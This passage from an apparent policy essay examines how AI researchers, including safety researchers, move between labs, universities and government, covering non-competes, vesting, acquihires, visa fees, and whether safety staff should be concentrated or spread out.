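If AI researchers behave similarly, strict rules in London or Boston may increase the concentration of talent in San Francisco. The researchers with the most collaborators would be the most likely to go, and they are also the best placed to spread a safety practice. But moving is harder for a Londoner, who needs a visa, than it was for an engineer in Detroit. A non-compete can also be enforced after someone moves to another state, as when a Massachusetts court kept the betting executive Michael Hermalyn out of a competing job in California.

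### Inventors at large, old companies

American inventors have become more concentrated in large, older companies. In *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (2023), Akcigit and Goldschlag linked patents to the employment records of more than 760,000 inventors. NBER's summary of the study, *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* (2023), reports that the share of inventors at companies more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees rose from 48.9% in 2000 to 57.3% in 2016. The share at companies no more than five years old fell from 14% to 7.5%.

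Inventors who joined incumbents earned 12.6% more than those who joined young firms, but their inventive output was 6–11% lower. The two groups' earnings and patent applications had followed similar paths in the four years before the move, so differences in the kind of person hired probably don't fully explain these gaps.

Akcigit and Goldschlag's explanation is that an incumbent may hire an inventor to stop a competitor from using her idea. Suppose a company earns 10 from its product, and an inventor's improved version would earn 13 but cost 5 to develop. The company won't develop it, because it would spend 5 to gain 3. A start-up with no existing product would spend 5 to gain 13, a profit of 8, and would take the company's customers. The company would therefore pay the inventor up to 10 to keep its market, while the start-up would offer at most 8. The inventor joins the company, which leaves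 her idea unused.

The employment data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they record how many patents people produced, not which ideas managers shelved. Large companies may also have given inventors slower projects. Free movement probably didn't cause the concentration, since the rates at which inventors were hired and left their jobs both fell over the same period, from about 7% to less than 4%.

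AI research partly reverses the national trend. Many researchers have moved from Google, an incumbent by this definition, to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are too young to be incumbents. But both younger companies now have valuable products to protect. A lab could, for instance, hire an outside critic whose test made its models look bad and then give her other work. There is no evidence that labs do this on purpose, but hiring her might limit her public criticism anyway, because she would need the lab's permission to publish her next test.

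### Where DeepMind's researchers went

Zeki Data, a British data company, has produced the most detailed count of moves between AI labs. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and interns. At DeepMind, arrivals outnumbered departures by about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023, but by only 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

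A lab's ratio of hires to departures can fall just because hiring slows. If a lab loses 50 people a year, its ratio is 12 to 1 when it hires 600 and 2 to 1 when it hires 100. Fast-growing labs therefore look good on this measure. Zeki found that research staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

Movement between labs spread talent more evenly among the leading ones, but most of it stayed within that small group. DeepMind had long dominated research hiring in Europe, and in 2022–23 it made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Anthropic and the French lab Mistral had gained the most. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together took 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August.

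Current and former staff told Nolan that they or their colleagues left because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. Zeki's researchers also suspect that DeepMind's stricter publication rules made it less attractive to scientists. The decline coincided with both those rules and the rise of DeepMind's rivals, so we can't separate their effects from the timing alone.

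Zeki's figures also leave out people who have no public profile, and someone on garden leave may keep listing DeepMind as her employer for months. The published account doesn't separate safety researchers from everyone else, or London from California.

### Leaving despite a non-compete

DeepMind lost these people even though it uses some of the longest non-competes in the industry, so the clauses don't prevent all departures. It is hard to estimate from these departures how many more researchers would have left without the clauses, because nobody can observe a DeepMind with the same pay, morale and rivals but no non-competes.

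Many of the people who left may never have had a noncompete clause. DeepMind has staff in California, where the clause would be void, and if most of the departures were there, we could learn almost nothing about London from the figures. Those who did have a clause may have waited for it to expire. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, slightly lowered one estimate of senior hiring by new AI labs because it expected garden leave of 6–12 months to delay start dates. The clauses could also have reduced DeepMind's ratio by putting people off joining, since a researcher choosing between two offers has reason to prefer the lab that won't keep her out of work for a year when she leaves.

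SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured the share of new employees who stayed at AI labs for at least two years. *#2 AI Labs* gives the results as 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, kept slightly more of its staff than DeepMind, so a lab evidently doesn't need non-competes to retain people. DeepMind's contracts might still help explain why it kept more of its staff than OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

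### Shares that vest slowly

Even if a lab can't forbid people to leave, it can make leaving expensive. Under a typical American vesting schedule, an employee earns her shares over four years and gets nothing if she leaves in the first year. If she is granted shares worth $4 million and resigns after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. If the share price has tripled by then, she gives up $7.5 million. The schedule therefore gives people the strongest financial reason to stay at the labs whose value is rising fastest.

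A rich rival can cancel this effect by offering her shares worth as much as those she would lose, but a university, a government institute or a small independent tester can't afford to. Slow vesting therefore deters moves out of the leading labs much more than moves between them.

Competition has weakened one financial reason for staying at a lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI cut the time new employees must wait for their first shares to vest from a year to six months in April 2025, and abolished the wait that December. This makes joining OpenAI less risky, since someone who finds after three months that its safety team has no influence can leave with some shares. A stock market listing can make leaving easier still, because staff can sell the shares they have already earned and use the money to support themselves in a lower-paid job.

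### Hiring a team without buying its company

Large companies also recruit whole teams at once. In an "acquihire", a company buys a start-up mainly for its engineers but also gets its assets and legal structure (Hutchinson, 2026). Hutchinson cites two law professors, John Coyle and Gregg Polsky, who thought founders in the 2010s preferred acquihires because selling a start-up brought more prestige than quitting it.

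In the newer version, the large company hires the founders and much of the team instead of buying the start-up. It also pays the start-up for a licence to its technology or for a minority stake. The start-up continues with whoever is left. SpaceDaily describes the practice as largely a way to avoid scrutiny from competition regulators.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI, 2024 | $650 million | Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and much of the team |
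| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Co-founder Noam Shazeer and colleagues |
| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | $14.3 billion | Chief executive Alexandr Wang |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | $20 billion | The chief executive, the president and many key staff |

These deals concentrate talent faster than ordinary recruitment does, and they remove a possible competitor. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review, according to LexisNexis. The next month, three Democratic senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let the companies escape that review (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). Warren and Blumenthal (2026) then asked Nvidia for the terms of its Groq deal, which they thought Nvidia had structured to evade regulators.

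A team that moves together can bring its safety routines with it, which a single recruit can rarely do. The start-up it leaves may still have customers while employing fewer people who know where its models fail.

The buyers can't be sure of keeping the people they pay for. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported that Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return. California's exception to its noncompete ban for people who sell a business may not cover a licence, so a company that uses a licence to avoid merger review may also give up its best legal way to keep the founder.

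### Agreements between employers and limits at borders

Silicon Valley companies once limited competition for staff through no-poach agreements, which led the Justice Department to sue in 2010. When Steve Jobs of Apple complained in 2007 that a Google recruiter had contacted one of his engineers, Google fired the recruiter. The companies settled with the government, and in 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement between four of them and about 64,000 workers. The economist Matthew Gibson later estimated that the agreements had cut salaries at the companies by 5.6%.

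A no-poach agreement can be worse for a researcher than a non-compete, because she never signed it and may not know it exists. It would also bind her even in California. No public evidence suggests that the leading AI labs have such an agreement now, and they hire each other's staff so often that one is unlikely. Hire-and-license deals might include one, since a start-up that has just lost half its team has a reason to ask the buyer not to hire the rest.

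Governments restrict movement too. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek was reportedly holding some employees' passports. Such limits keep researchers in the country and cut them off from the conferences and friendships through which distant labs learn from each other. Chinese and American labs have few other ways to share safety practices, so the loss is probably greater than it would be between two labs in San Francisco.

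In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on many new H-1B visa applications for workers abroad. The fee equals two months' salary for a researcher paid $600,000 a year at a lab, but it might equal most of a year's salary at a non-profit that tests models. A fixed fee therefore steers foreign researchers towards the richest employers.

### Where the safety researchers work

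Nobody has published a reliable count of safety researchers by lab. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures as roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Anthropic and DeepMind together.

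Signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, are another rough indicator, and they give a different result. By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed. Of these, 533 (47%) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, although Google is a far larger company than Anthropic. But signatories don't necessarily work on safety. They include several labs' chief scientists, and people may find it easier to sign where their managers already have.

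So one source puts the largest group at OpenAI, and the other puts it at Anthropic. The sources probably differ in whom they count as working on safety. Someone who filters harmful requests to a chatbot and someone who studies whether future models might deceive their developers both work on safety, but neither could easily do the other's job.

Individuals have moved between OpenAI and Anthropic in both directions. Jan Leike left OpenAI's safety team for Anthropic in 2024, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for a senior safety post, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). A lab short of safety experts can pay to attract them if its managers want them enough.

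### One strong team or several smaller ones

Many people in the field think that too many safety researchers choose Anthropic. Xu argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that DeepMind might well build the most capable models, because it has so much talent and owns its computers, so it needs a strong safety department. Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, which could draw them there even when they would do more good elsewhere. Xu also warned that Anthropic rents its computing power and could run into trouble if a supplier became a competitor. If most safety researchers worked there, such trouble would disrupt much of the field's work at once.

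In replies to Xu, commenters argued for gathering in one place because strong researchers learn from each other and improve each other's work. They added that Anthropic may give researchers more computing power, and that a smaller company is easier to influence than a large, bureaucratic one. One commenter thought it valuable to have at least one lab with a really good safety culture, and doubted that outsiders could achieve this at DeepMind. Xu had cited DeepMind's new safety team near San Francisco, which included Alex Turner, as a reason to consider working there. Turner has since resigned over the Pentagon contract, which gives some support to the doubts about DeepMind.

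The better arrangement depends on how much a small team can do. Suppose two labs divide 100 safety researchers between them, and each lab would have a 10% chance of a serious accident with none. In the first case below, every 25 researchers at a lab halve its risk. In the second, a team of at least 60 cuts the risk to 1%, and a smaller team doesn't reduce it.

| Chance of an accident at either lab | 80 at one lab, 20 at the other | 50 at each |
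|---|---|---|
| Every 25 researchers halve the risk | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Only a team of 60 or more helps | 10.9% | 19.0% |

Spreading people out is better in the first case and worse in the second. Real safety work probably has a threshold, but one lower than 60. Two or three people can hardly test a frontier model for biological, cyber and other dangers before every launch, but thirty might manage the most important tests. Above that level, each extra researcher probably adds less than the one before. If so, the next researcher would usually reduce risk more at a lab with a small team than at one with hundreds, provided the first lab's managers listen to her.

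Publication makes concentration less harmful. A large team at one lab can develop methods that every lab uses, and research on the inner mechanisms of models has spread partly in this way. But the other labs still need employees who can apply the methods and employees who will object to a rushed launch.

Researchers who gather in one lab have more allies when they disagree with managers. But they also have the same employer, circle of friends and financial stake in the company, so they may all overlook the same fault. If that lab behaves badly, a large proportion of the field's experts will have contractual and financial reasons not to criticise it.

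The same forces are drawing people away from universities. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarises a July 2026 report by The Information on computer science professors who had left for AI companies that year, mainly for computing power that their universities couldn't provide. Two of them, Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li, joined Meta. They had helped write *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 public test of how far GPT models could be trusted. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, expected that most colleagues on leave at labs would stay there.

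In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Some researchers do leave the labs, however. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute, and Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR. Non-competes rarely cover such moves. The larger obstacles are the salary, unvested shares and computing power that a researcher gives up. A government could reduce these obstacles by paying its testers more and giving them access to the models.
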